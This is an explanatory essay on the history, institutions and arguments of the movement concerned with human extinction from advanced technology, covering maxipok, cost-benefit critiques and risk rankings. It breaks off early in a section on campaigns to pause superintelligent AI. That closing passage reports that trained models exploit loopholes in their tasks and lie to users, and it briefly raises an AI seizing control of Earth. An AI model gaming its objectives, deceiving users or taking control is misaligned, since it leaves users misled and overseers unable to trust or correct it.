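# Human Extinction from Advanced Technology as an Organised Cause: Catastrophic-Risk Groups, Their Priorities, and How They Differ from Transhumanists and Technoprogressives

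## How worry about human extinction became an organised cause

Since about 2000, a loose network of research institutes, funders, email lists and campaigns has formed around the danger that artificial intelligence, engineered pathogens or other new technologies could end humanity. Its members study how such a disaster might happen and press governments and companies to prevent it. The network is closely linked to two other movements. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed mental capacity. Technoprogressives want many of the same technologies, provided democratic governments regulate them and make them widely available. The three groups have shared founders and a journal and have spoken at many of the same conferences, and in the early years they were often hard to tell apart.

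### Three kinds of risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction risk is narrower still and covers only cases in which no humans survive.

A plague that killed half of humanity, some four billion people, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A tyranny that took over the whole world and could never be removed would be an existential catastrophe even if hardly anyone died, because humanity would permanently lose whatever it might have become. Human extinction would be both a global and an existential catastrophe. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risk*, a set of answers to common questions, explains why some futures in which people survive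 still count as existential catastrophes.

The scheme ranks the tyranny as graver than a plague that kills four billion people because it gives so much weight to the long future. This ranking can look perverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave "existential risk" its present sense, drew from that weighting a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Someone who cares less about people not yet born may well think the plague worse, and nothing in the definitions shows that view to be wrong.

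Researchers also have more evidence about global catastrophic risks than about human extinction. On its conference website, the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, defined global catastrophic risks and listed disasters that each killed more than 10 million people. The list includes the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China, the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, the famine of the Great Leap Forward and both world wars. Researchers can count such events and roughly estimate how often they occur, but human extinction has not happened, so any estimate of its probability has to rest on something other than past frequency.

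### The technologies first singled out

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) treats nuclear holocaust as the familiar threat, and its abstract names two newer ones, nanotech systems and machine intelligence. In October 2008 the newsletter of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a technoprogressive think tank, excerpted a piece by the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov. He sorted the dangers into "bio, nano, and AI/robotics", by then the usual list, and judged that these made up the vast majority of the threat over the coming century.

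The worry about artificial intelligence is that a system far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that they could not then stop it. The worry about biotechnology is that a small group might design or alter a pathogen and start a pandemic. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things with machines that position matter atom by atom. Such machines, which no one has built, could in principle copy themselves, so the technology's supporters expected production, including of weapons, to grow exponentially.

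People who had grown up with nuclear weapons came to see newer technologies as a separate problem, largely because software, germs and the imagined nanotech assembler can be copied or can copy themselves. A nuclear warhead explodes once, and making another takes the industry of a state. This difference is also why so much of the early discussion concerned things that did not yet exist.

### From the atomic scientists to the institutes

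Atomic scientists were the first to organise around this worry. In 1945, some of those who had worked on the bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which has kept the Doomsday Clock since 1947. The Clock's keepers move its hands closer to midnight when they judge that humanity is closer to destroying itself. In a September 2008 essay, *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny suggested that the Clock may have been the first effort to teach the general public that extinction was a real possibility. That is uncertain, because midnight on the Clock stands for catastrophic destruction, which some people might survive. Mass movements against nuclear weapons followed, including Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. They opposed a single kind of weapon that had already been built and that only a few governments held.

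The later cause grew out of a very different group. According to *Support our future*, published by the Extropy Institute, Max More and Tom Bell formed the institute in 1990 to bring together people interested in emerging technologies, life extension and the future. The institute published a journal, held five conferences and ran the "extropians" email list, where much of the transhumanism of the 1990s took shape. A message of May 1998, *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, announced that one list would stay open to any topic, including "the basics", while another, for paying members, would discuss ideas in depth and share strategies for spreading extropian ideas and living by them. The examples in the message are life extension, intelligence increase and psychological improvement, and do not include extinction. The extropians planned to live for a very long time, and they seem to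 have discussed catastrophe mainly as a threat to that plan.

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* fits that reading. It presents its subject as part of a larger need to understand the passage from a human to a "posthuman" society and the pitfalls along the way. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a transhumanist journal. The field's founding text is therefore a transhumanist paper about how the transhumanist future might go wrong, and people with no interest in a posthuman society took up the term "existential risk" only later.

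Singularitarians, who expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence and wanted that to go well, had their own email lists. In June 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence sent two draft chapters to one of them, SL4. One was on artificial intelligence and the other on the biases that distort people's judgement of global risks. He copied the message, *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), to seven other addresses, including the Extropy Institute's chat list and the World Transhumanist Association's discussion list, and asked readers to report any gross mistakes. The chapters were for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic volume that Bostrom was editing and Oxford University Press published in 2008.

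Much the same people ran the first institutes. Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded the IEET in 2004, and the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 with Bostrom as director. The IEET's newsletter, *Emergence* (2009), still described him as the IEET's chair in an item about the Oxford institute's videos. Outside the universities, the Lifeboat Foundation was collecting supporters. KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation assembles 200 experts to deal with future existential risks* (2006) reported a scientific advisory board of 200 people in 23 sub-boards, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Nobel physicist Frank Wilczek. The list shows that well-known people would lend their names, but it is poor evidence that they did much else.

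Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* reported that its scholars meant to draw up a "doomsday list" of possible disasters for politicians and the public. The centre's own early description of its work, quoted in BioEdge's *Universal bereavement, an inspiring achievement*, listed artificial intelligence, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and the extreme effects of climate change. The centre conceded that the seriousness of these risks was hard to assess, but held that this was itself a cause for concern, given the stakes. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because uncertainty about the size of a danger is a good reason to study it but does not make it any larger.

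The Future of Life Institute began work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2014. CSER's notice *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* describes a launch panel chaired by the actor Alan Alda, with the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, the technology researcher Andrew McAfee, Jaan Tallinn and Wilczek. The institute spoke of developing "optimistic visions of the future" as well as averting disaster. By then effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money does the most good, had begun to bring the field many more recruits and donors than the email lists ever had. Many of them came through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and had no particular attachment to transhumanism.

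The cause's vocabulary spread beyond its own members. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) reviewed both terms for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council. Their review was groundwork for a briefing note on hazards with "catastrophic or existential potential" that the two bodies published in 2023.

The Oxford institute closed in April 2024, before that review was published. The Live Forever Club's *Survival of Humanity* news page carries the *Guardian*'s headline of 19 April, "Oxford university shuts down the Future of Humanity Institute". The accompanying line describes a Musk-backed institute that collapsed after its leader's past remarks and the controversies around longtermism, but it does not establish that these caused the closure. The field lost the source of most of its early concepts, though by 2024 it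 could continue without the institute. The club is for people who hope to live forever, and its continued coverage of human extinction reflects the subject's origins in similar circles.

### The IEET's list on existential risks

Besides publishing a newsletter and a journal, the IEET ran several email lists, including one on existential risks. Its July 2008 newsletter reprinted the titles of twelve recent posts from that list. Three linked to an article on the spread of survivalism in the United States, a warning that the country was unprepared for an asteroid strike, and a *New York Times* piece on disasters and preparedness. Another covered the Hyogo Framework, the United Nations plan for reducing disaster losses. One discussed the economist Martin Weitzman's work on the "bad fat tail" of climate change, meaning extreme outcomes that are improbable but still likely enough to account for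 much of the expected damage. Another concerned science fiction about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large and old galaxy shows no sign of other civilisations. One proposed explanation is that they destroy themselves. The remaining six were two reports from a conference at Oxford, an item about a game on pandemics, another about a game called Superstruct, an essay by the sceptic Michael Shermer on global integration, and a call for "collaborative civilizational resilience activism".

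None of the twelve titles mentions artificial intelligence, biotechnology or nanotechnology. Anissimov's confident ranking came out under the same institute's name two months later, so the members who wrote theory were evidently attending to different things from those who forwarded links. The December issue of the IEET's *EMERGENCE* (2008) has six more titles from the list. They look much like the July batch, with asteroids again, a world disaster map, and a piece on whether people are hard-wired to ignore catastrophic climate change. Two are general round-ups, "10 Ways the World Could End" and "Four catastrophic threats to our world", which may have covered the new technologies. Eighteen titles from two months are also a small sample.

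On this evidence, the list was used mostly to circulate news and reports. Members passed on news, the newsletter's editor selected some of it for people who had not subscribed, and people who had missed meetings could read reports of them. Asteroid astronomers, disaster officials, climate economists and game designers had separate audiences and journals, but the list grouped their work under one heading, which implied that it was all one subject. The Future of Humanity Institute was making the same case in academic language when it called global catastrophic risk, as a field of enquiry, "a useful, coherent and important endeavour". The titles do not show how many people subscribed, whether they argued with one another, or whether the list changed what anyone did.

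The list later changed its name. In late May 2009, the footer of the IEET's newsletter, *Emergence*, included an "IEET Catastrophic Risks list". By August, the footer of *Emergence* (2009), in an issue posted under the name of Athena Andreadis, included an "IEET Catastrophic Risks/Secure Future list". Its web address still ended in "existential", so this was almost certainly the old list under a new title. Neither issue gives a reason for the change, or a charter or statement of purpose. The new name suited the contents better, since most of what members forwarded concerned disasters that a large part of humanity would survive.

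Other lists were more explicit about their aims than the IEET's, which was more like a noticeboard. The Lifeboat Foundation planned a research programme for its X-Risks Network group, which it described as a project to combine a Bayesian network (which links probabilities to one another), a map of debates and a project tracker in a single graph. Members were then to work out which actions would reduce existential risk the most.

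The IEET's readers were not generally pessimistic either. The August 2009 issue that Andreadis posted reports a poll on civilisation's chances of surviving to the end of the century, in which every positive or neutral answer drew more votes than any negative one.

### Oxford and Mountain View, 2008

The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the conference mentioned in those July posts at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page, the topics ranged across nuclear terrorism, supernovae, comets and asteroids, the long-term fate of the universe, pandemics, nanotechnology and the loss of biodiversity. The institute's provisional programme had the former diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell giving the opening lecture on Thursday evening, followed by the launch of *Global Catastrophic Risks* over wine. The law professor Jonathan Wiener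 was to start the Friday session with "The Tragedy of the Uncommons", followed by Yudkowsky's "Rationally Considering the End of the World".

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* page lists 25 speakers. They include David Morrison of NASA, Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, which funds work against nuclear weapons, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN, whose new particle collider some people feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Only four came from the futurist organisations: Hughes from the IEET, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky. The conference mattered to these four because sharing a platform with a NASA scientist and a nonproliferation expert gave them a standing that no email list could.

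Some of the talks were quite technical. One abstract in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008) argues that for some kinds of disaster, such as wars and earthquakes, most of the expected harm comes from the rare extreme events that kill most people on Earth. The best response depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand a disaster, which nobody at the conference could have measured very well. If they differ little, an event slightly worse than the extreme ones would kill everyone, and the only hope is prevention. If they differ a lot, some people will survive almost anything, and it may be worth deliberately increasing the differences by building refuges from which a few survivors could restart society.

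The day after the conference closed, many participants stayed for a policy workshop with the James Martin Institute's Policy Foresight Programme. The Future of Humanity Institute's report, *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), includes the idea of an international process to assess emerging biotechnologies that could make biological weapons easier to design and produce, and to identify regulation that would reduce the risk. Hughes told the IEET's readers that everyone had had "a glorious time considering the end of civilization", while Bostrom, in Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008), rejected both ignoring the risks and "gloomy despondency", and asked for the most cost-effective steps towards a safer world.

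The IEET, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Lifeboat Foundation jointly organised the second meeting, a one-day seminar on 14 November 2008 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. The July newsletter called it "Preventing Extinction", but by October the IEET's calendar listed it as "Global Catastrophic Risks: Building a Resilient Civilization". The email list made the same change from the narrower term to the wider one some months later. The Lifeboat Foundation's announcement, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), set the fee at $100 in advance or $150 at the door and urged participants to read Bostrom and Ćirković's volume beforehand.

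That announcement named Bostrom and the nonproliferation scholar William Potter as faculty. Neither appears among the speakers in the IEET's *Reports from Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Mountain View CA* (2008), which lists twelve talks by eleven people. Four of the eleven, Hughes, Treder, Yudkowsky and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, had also been on the Oxford programme. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, analysed the risk of nuclear deterrence. Bruce Damer spoke on asteroids and comets, and the IEET's George Dvorsky on political extremism. Nanotechnology or very small sensors came up in four talks. Treder thought one of these, on a "weather machine" that would control the Earth's climate, was perhaps the most disturbing of the day. None of the twelve titles mentions artificial intelligence, and Yudkowsky, whose institute existed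 to work on it, spoke about cognitive biases.

The Friday seminar on extinction led straight into Convergence 08, a weekend gathering in the same Mountain View building that covered many other subjects. Its sponsors included the World Transhumanist Association (by then also called Humanity+), the Singularity Institute, the Immortality Institute, the Methuselah Foundation (which promotes research against ageing) and the libertarian Reason Foundation. The futurists, who had spent four days at Oxford among astronomers and arms-control experts, were in familiar company in Mountain View.

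### Groups active in 2026

The network has since become larger and more specialised. University centres and small independent institutes, such as the Cambridge centre and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (founded in 2011), still study the full range of risks. The University of Chicago has an Existential Risk Laboratory, whose mailing list sends subscribers events, announcements and opportunities, unlike the free-for-all of the extropian list. Campaign groups ask governments to pause or ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Biosecurity groups work against engineered pandemics. Other researchers focus more on how fragile societies fail than on particular technologies. Philanthropic funders, many of them with roots in effective altruism, pay for a good share of this work.

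The older transhumanist and technoprogressive groups are also still active, with other priorities. Humanity+'s *Conferences, Summits, Roundtables, Publications* page puts healthy longevity first among the organisation's aims, ahead of ethical advances in AI and developing nanotechnology. Humanity+ chose "Existential Opportunity" as the theme for an AI summit planned for 2024. The IEET's *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) describes a fellowship on artificial intelligence and human cognition, part of a programme on brain-computer interfaces that runs to 2026. The fellow's subjects include neural devices and personal identity, immersive virtual reality, radical longevity and mind uploading.

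## The case for putting extinction first, and how risks are listed and ranked

The groups that rank human extinction above other problems mostly rely on one argument, which is largely about people who do not exist yet. Bostrom stated it most fully in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Toby Ord, then his colleague at Oxford, brought it to a much wider public with the book *The Precipice* (2020), and funders in effective altruism have drawn on both.

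### From future lives to maxipok

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

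To argue that preventing extinction should take priority, Bostrom makes some simplifying assumptions about value. A person's life usually has significant positive value, two similar lives have twice the value of one, and a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. On these assumptions, extinction would mean losing the value of every life that would otherwise have followed. His most cautious estimate of how many lives that is leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Including space settlement and computer minds raises his lower bound to 10⁵² lives.

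The last step uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an action lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives, that reduction is worth 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives in expectation. (Bostrom's next calculation, which uses the 10⁵² figure, is wrong by a factor of ten billion given its own inputs.) Hardly any ordinary project could do as much good, and Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should treat existential risk as a dominant consideration.

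This reasoning underlies maxipok, though Bostrom accepts that people have moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can remove existential risk entirely, so the worst case always includes extinction, and Bostrom concludes that followers of maximin ought to "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

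Many people will not accept that a life that has not begun counts as much as one in progress. Bostrom offers them other reasons to care about extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, thought that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, and one might also feel a duty to pass on what earlier generations handed down. These are good reasons to think extinction exceptionally bad. But they don't provide a number of future lives, such as 10¹⁶, to multiply by a reduction in risk, so they cannot show that a minute reduction matters more than curing a disease.

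### Counting only people now alive

In a world of ten billion people with no one after them, the same cut in extinction risk of one millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred lives in expectation instead of a hundred million. The case for very small cuts therefore depends almost entirely on future people.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, multiplies a 3 per cent chance of extinction over the next century by a population of ten billion to get 300 million expected deaths in *The case for reducing existential risks*. The organisation thinks this is probably more than malaria and the other diseases of poverty will kill over the same period. It adds at least another 100 million expected deaths for disasters that kill a billion people without ending civilisation. But these totals measure the whole problem, which nobody knows how to eliminate, so a government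 or donor needs to know how much risk a given sum of money would remove.

The philosophers Shulman and Thornley (2024) try to answer that for the United States in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* Carl Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of this work, so he was not disinterested, but the method is the one American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. The paper considers disasters that would kill at least five billion people. It takes its probabilities for the next century from Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying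 in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures to reduce the risk of global catastrophe would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They assume that it would cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would save an expected 181,500 lives.

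They price those lives using the value of a statistical life, which takes what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death and scales it up to one whole death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

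Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are twenty times the costs. The weak input is the size of the cut, for which Shulman and Thornley have no model. They ask readers to imagine a very large set of worlds like this one and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points. That sounds achievable if the risk over the decade really is 1.85 per cent, because the package would have to remove only about a thirtieth of it. It sounds much harder if the true risk is a tenth as large, because the package would then have to remove a third of it.

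The pandemic measures have firmer support because they would also help against ordinary pandemics. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that basis, lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this approach partly because Bostrom's would demand too much. A government that gave full weight to 10¹⁶ future lives would have reason to cut pensions, parks and much medical care to build underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley think an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures are justified under either approach and each further measure removes less risk. If safer laboratories and early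 detection would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first to be adopted would remove half a percentage point and the second only a quarter.

Refuges are the main thing a cost-benefit policy might leave out. They would save few people now alive but might save the species. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much they care about this. If each American contributed $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. They also cite a survey that supports Parfit's guess about most people. Only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but the share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Many people seem not to have thought about the long term until they were asked to.

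### If the danger never passes

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, but disputes the usual calculation of the value of reducing extinction risk. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that reducing the risk is often less valuable when the risk is higher, contrary to what people usually assume. If the risk is high in this century and in every later one, humanity probably has a short future whatever anyone does now, so reducing the risk today protects fewer future lives.

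Suppose that every century of human life has the same value and carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 0.8, of surviving two is 0.64, and so on. Adding up the whole series gives an expected future of four centuries. Halving the risk for this century only would change the series to 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.576 and so on, which adds up to 4.5 centuries, a gain of half a century. Eliminating this century's risk would gain one century.

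Under these assumptions, cutting this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth about fifty lives, instead of Bostrom's hundred million. With a billion people living for a hundred years each, a century holds a billion lives, so the expected future holds four billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, part of a series on how such estimates became inflated, opens with Bostrom's passage. The cut is worth a hundred million lives only if it applies to the total risk over the whole billion years, which is a far greater achievement than making one century slightly safer.

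Assuming that the future grows in value strengthens the case for reducing risk less than one might expect. In one of Thorstad's models, a century's value rises with the square of its distance, so the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times the present one. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present centuries, while cutting a 0.2 per cent risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000. Vanderbilt University's headline for the paper, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, is not quite right, because on Thorstad's account optimism makes a reduction more valuable but no easier to achieve.

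Defenders of Bostrom's argument usually reply that the risk will not stay high. They think humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when its power exceeds its wisdom, and that later centuries will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad calculated how such a fall in risk would affect the value of reducing risk now. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth.

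| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The reply works if the dangerous period is brief and the risk afterwards is extremely low. Bostrom had already given some reasons to expect this. Once people live in many self-sustaining space colonies, a disaster on one planet cannot kill them all. A mature civilisation would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and it would have superintelligent advisers to help it plan.

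Thorstad doubts that space settlement would help soon enough. It could protect humanity against asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but a machine that had taken control of Earth would hardly be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Matthew Rendall disputed this in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), but agreed that without some "real game-changer" humanity's long-run prospects look poor. Thorstad is more respectful of an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer and have more to lose. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. The result also depends on societies spending close to the ideal amount on safety. More generally, if powerful new technology makes this century dangerous, later centuries will have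 more of it.

A footnote sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. This leaves a large gap in the case against the time of perils hypothesis, because many of the people who rate the present danger highest expect superintelligence to arrive fairly soon and either destroy humanity or make it much safer.

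The reply also works for someone who has little confidence in it. Someone who sees just a 1 per cent chance of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million per century should still value the same cut at about 160 centuries. As in Bostrom's sum, a small chance of an enormous payoff determines the conclusion, which makes many people uneasy.

Thorstad's objection undermines the claim that almost any reduction in extinction risk, however small, outweighs everything else. It has little effect on Shulman and Thornley's calculation, since most of the benefits they count go to people already alive. Extinction also remains a serious problem even if the objection is right, because half a century of life for the whole of humanity is a great deal to lose.

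### Futures that survive but go badly

Other critics agree that the long term takes priority but reject maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes a case in which terrorists have gained the means to kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in a more authoritarian society and make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the world government and 99 without it, yet maxipok favours the world government.

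The rule is safe to follow only if nearly all possible futures are either excellent or close to worthless, so that moving from one group to the other matters far more than any improvement within either. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if futures vary continuously in value. The example is artificial, but real decisions may have the same structure. Who controls advanced AI, or who may claim resources in space, could shape society for a very long time without causing human extinction.

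### How the lists differ

Bostrom's first list, in *Existential Risks*, already included futures in which people survive. It has four classes. A bang is a sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life from Earth. In a crunch, people survive but can never become posthuman, perhaps because they have used up the resources needed to rebuild. In a shriek, a posthuman world arises, but it is a very narrow version of what would have been desirable, such as one controlled by a single uploaded mind. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value.

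Bostrom also ranked the bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and third the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that someone turns off. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth, with natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming at the bottom. Superintelligence and engineered pathogens now head most lists, but Bostrom ranked both below the misuse of a technology that nobody has built, which is a reason not to treat any current order as settled.

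Three of the classes use posthumanity as their measure, so someone content with human life as it is would count fewer disasters. In 2013 Bostrom replaced the classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The new measure was "technological maturity", a state in which productivity and control over nature are close to the highest levels anyone could achieve. This sounds more neutral, but he still held that permanently preventing any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

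Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, sorted dangers mainly by where they come from. The current risks were extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic and global system collapse. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes were risks from outside human activity. The emerging risks were synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and unknown consequences, and bad global governance in the future had its own category. The numbering only follows these groups, although IBTimes UK reported that climate change and nuclear war were "topping the list".

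The test for inclusion was whether a risk had "potentially infinite outcomes", in the words of the executive summary, *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation*, so a risk could qualify on its worst case alone, however improbable. The list also mixes particular disasters with general weaknesses such as system collapse. Some researchers regard these weaknesses as the more basic problem. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020*, the foundation's annual report, had no separate chapter on nanotechnology, system collapse or governance. It still covered climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI, alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

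Organisations that have to divide money or staff between risks keep shorter lists. The Future of Life Institute has concentrated on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has separate funds for AI and biosecurity and a general fund for threats to civilisation, according to the grants directory Granted AI. It also funds work on clean air, lead poisoning and farmed animals, so even it does not put extinction ahead of everything else.

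Coefficient Giving's grants show its priorities more clearly than its list of funds does. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organisation's commitments to AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

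### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually rank problems by three factors. Importance is how much good would come from solving a given share of the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how little effort others already put into it. 80,000 Hours calls the same factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. The factors are roughly multiplied together, so a low score on one can cancel a high score on another. Neglectedness matters because extra money usually does less good as a field grows. An extra $1 million doubles the funding of a field that has $1 million, but adds only a thousandth to one that has $1 billion.

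The risks differ in importance mostly because their estimated probabilities differ. Ord's rough figures for existential catastrophe within a century are 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. On those figures, AI is 100,000 times as important as asteroids, and no plausible difference in cost could make up for that. Astronomers already track large objects in the sky, and Ord thinks research on deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea because the same technology could send one towards Earth.

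Climate change is a closer case. 80,000 Hours cites estimates of a 10 per cent chance of more than 6 degrees of warming, which would be a disaster, but thinks even 13 degrees would be unlikely to cause extinction directly. Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary*, last updated in 2019, also puts biotechnology and AI first and treats most of the catastrophic risk from climate change as indirect. Climate change also scores lower on neglectedness because it already has a mass movement behind it. Someone who cares mainly about harm in the coming decades, whether or not civilisation survives, could reasonably rank it much higher.

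Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, explains why catastrophic risks get too little attention. Future people cannot vote or pay for protection, and no single country gets all the benefit of preventing a global disaster. People also react to a million deaths much as they do to a hundred million. The charity compares donating in this area to investing in an uncrowded market, where returns can be unusually large.

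AI risk, at least, is becoming less neglected. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million in 2020 on reducing existential risk from AI. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit at least twenty times as much in a year. By the logic of the ranking, an extra dollar should do less good now than in 2020, unless the danger has grown or there are many more good projects to fund. The danger may have grown. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team warns in its 2026 call for proposals that AI could make it easier to develop new biological weapons, which would link the two risks at the top of the ranking.

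Agreement among these organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent of one another. Founders Pledge based its recommendations partly on research by Open Philanthropy, which had given it grants. Ord, whose probability estimates appear in many of these comparisons, was a trustee of 80,000 Hours.

The ranking also depends on whose lives count. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, but the chance that such a war would permanently destroy humanity's potential at only 0.1 per cent. Nuclear war therefore ranks well below AI and engineered pandemics for someone who cares mainly about the far future, but close to the top for a government trying to protect its present citizens.

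## Campaigns to pause or ban superintelligent AI

Much of the money for AI safety funds work to make advanced systems safer while companies go on building them. Some campaigners think this cannot work in time and want the companies to stop. The oldest of their organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The campaign groups PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI started in 2023 or 2024. The four organisations disagree about tactics, sometimes bitterly, but rely on much the same argument.

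### Why the campaigners want a halt

MIRI's governance team gives the most detailed version of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which begins with how companies make these systems. An automated training process, rather than a programmer writing behaviour by hand, adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. Nobody can read the weights well enough to predict how the model will act in a situation unlike its training. Developers therefore cannot simply install a goal. They reward behaviour that looks right, and the model may learn something else that earns the same reward.

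Alignment is the task of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Despite developers' efforts, current models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Scher and colleagues see the failure to fix these easier problems as a sign that companies will not solve the harder ones before they build a superintelligence.

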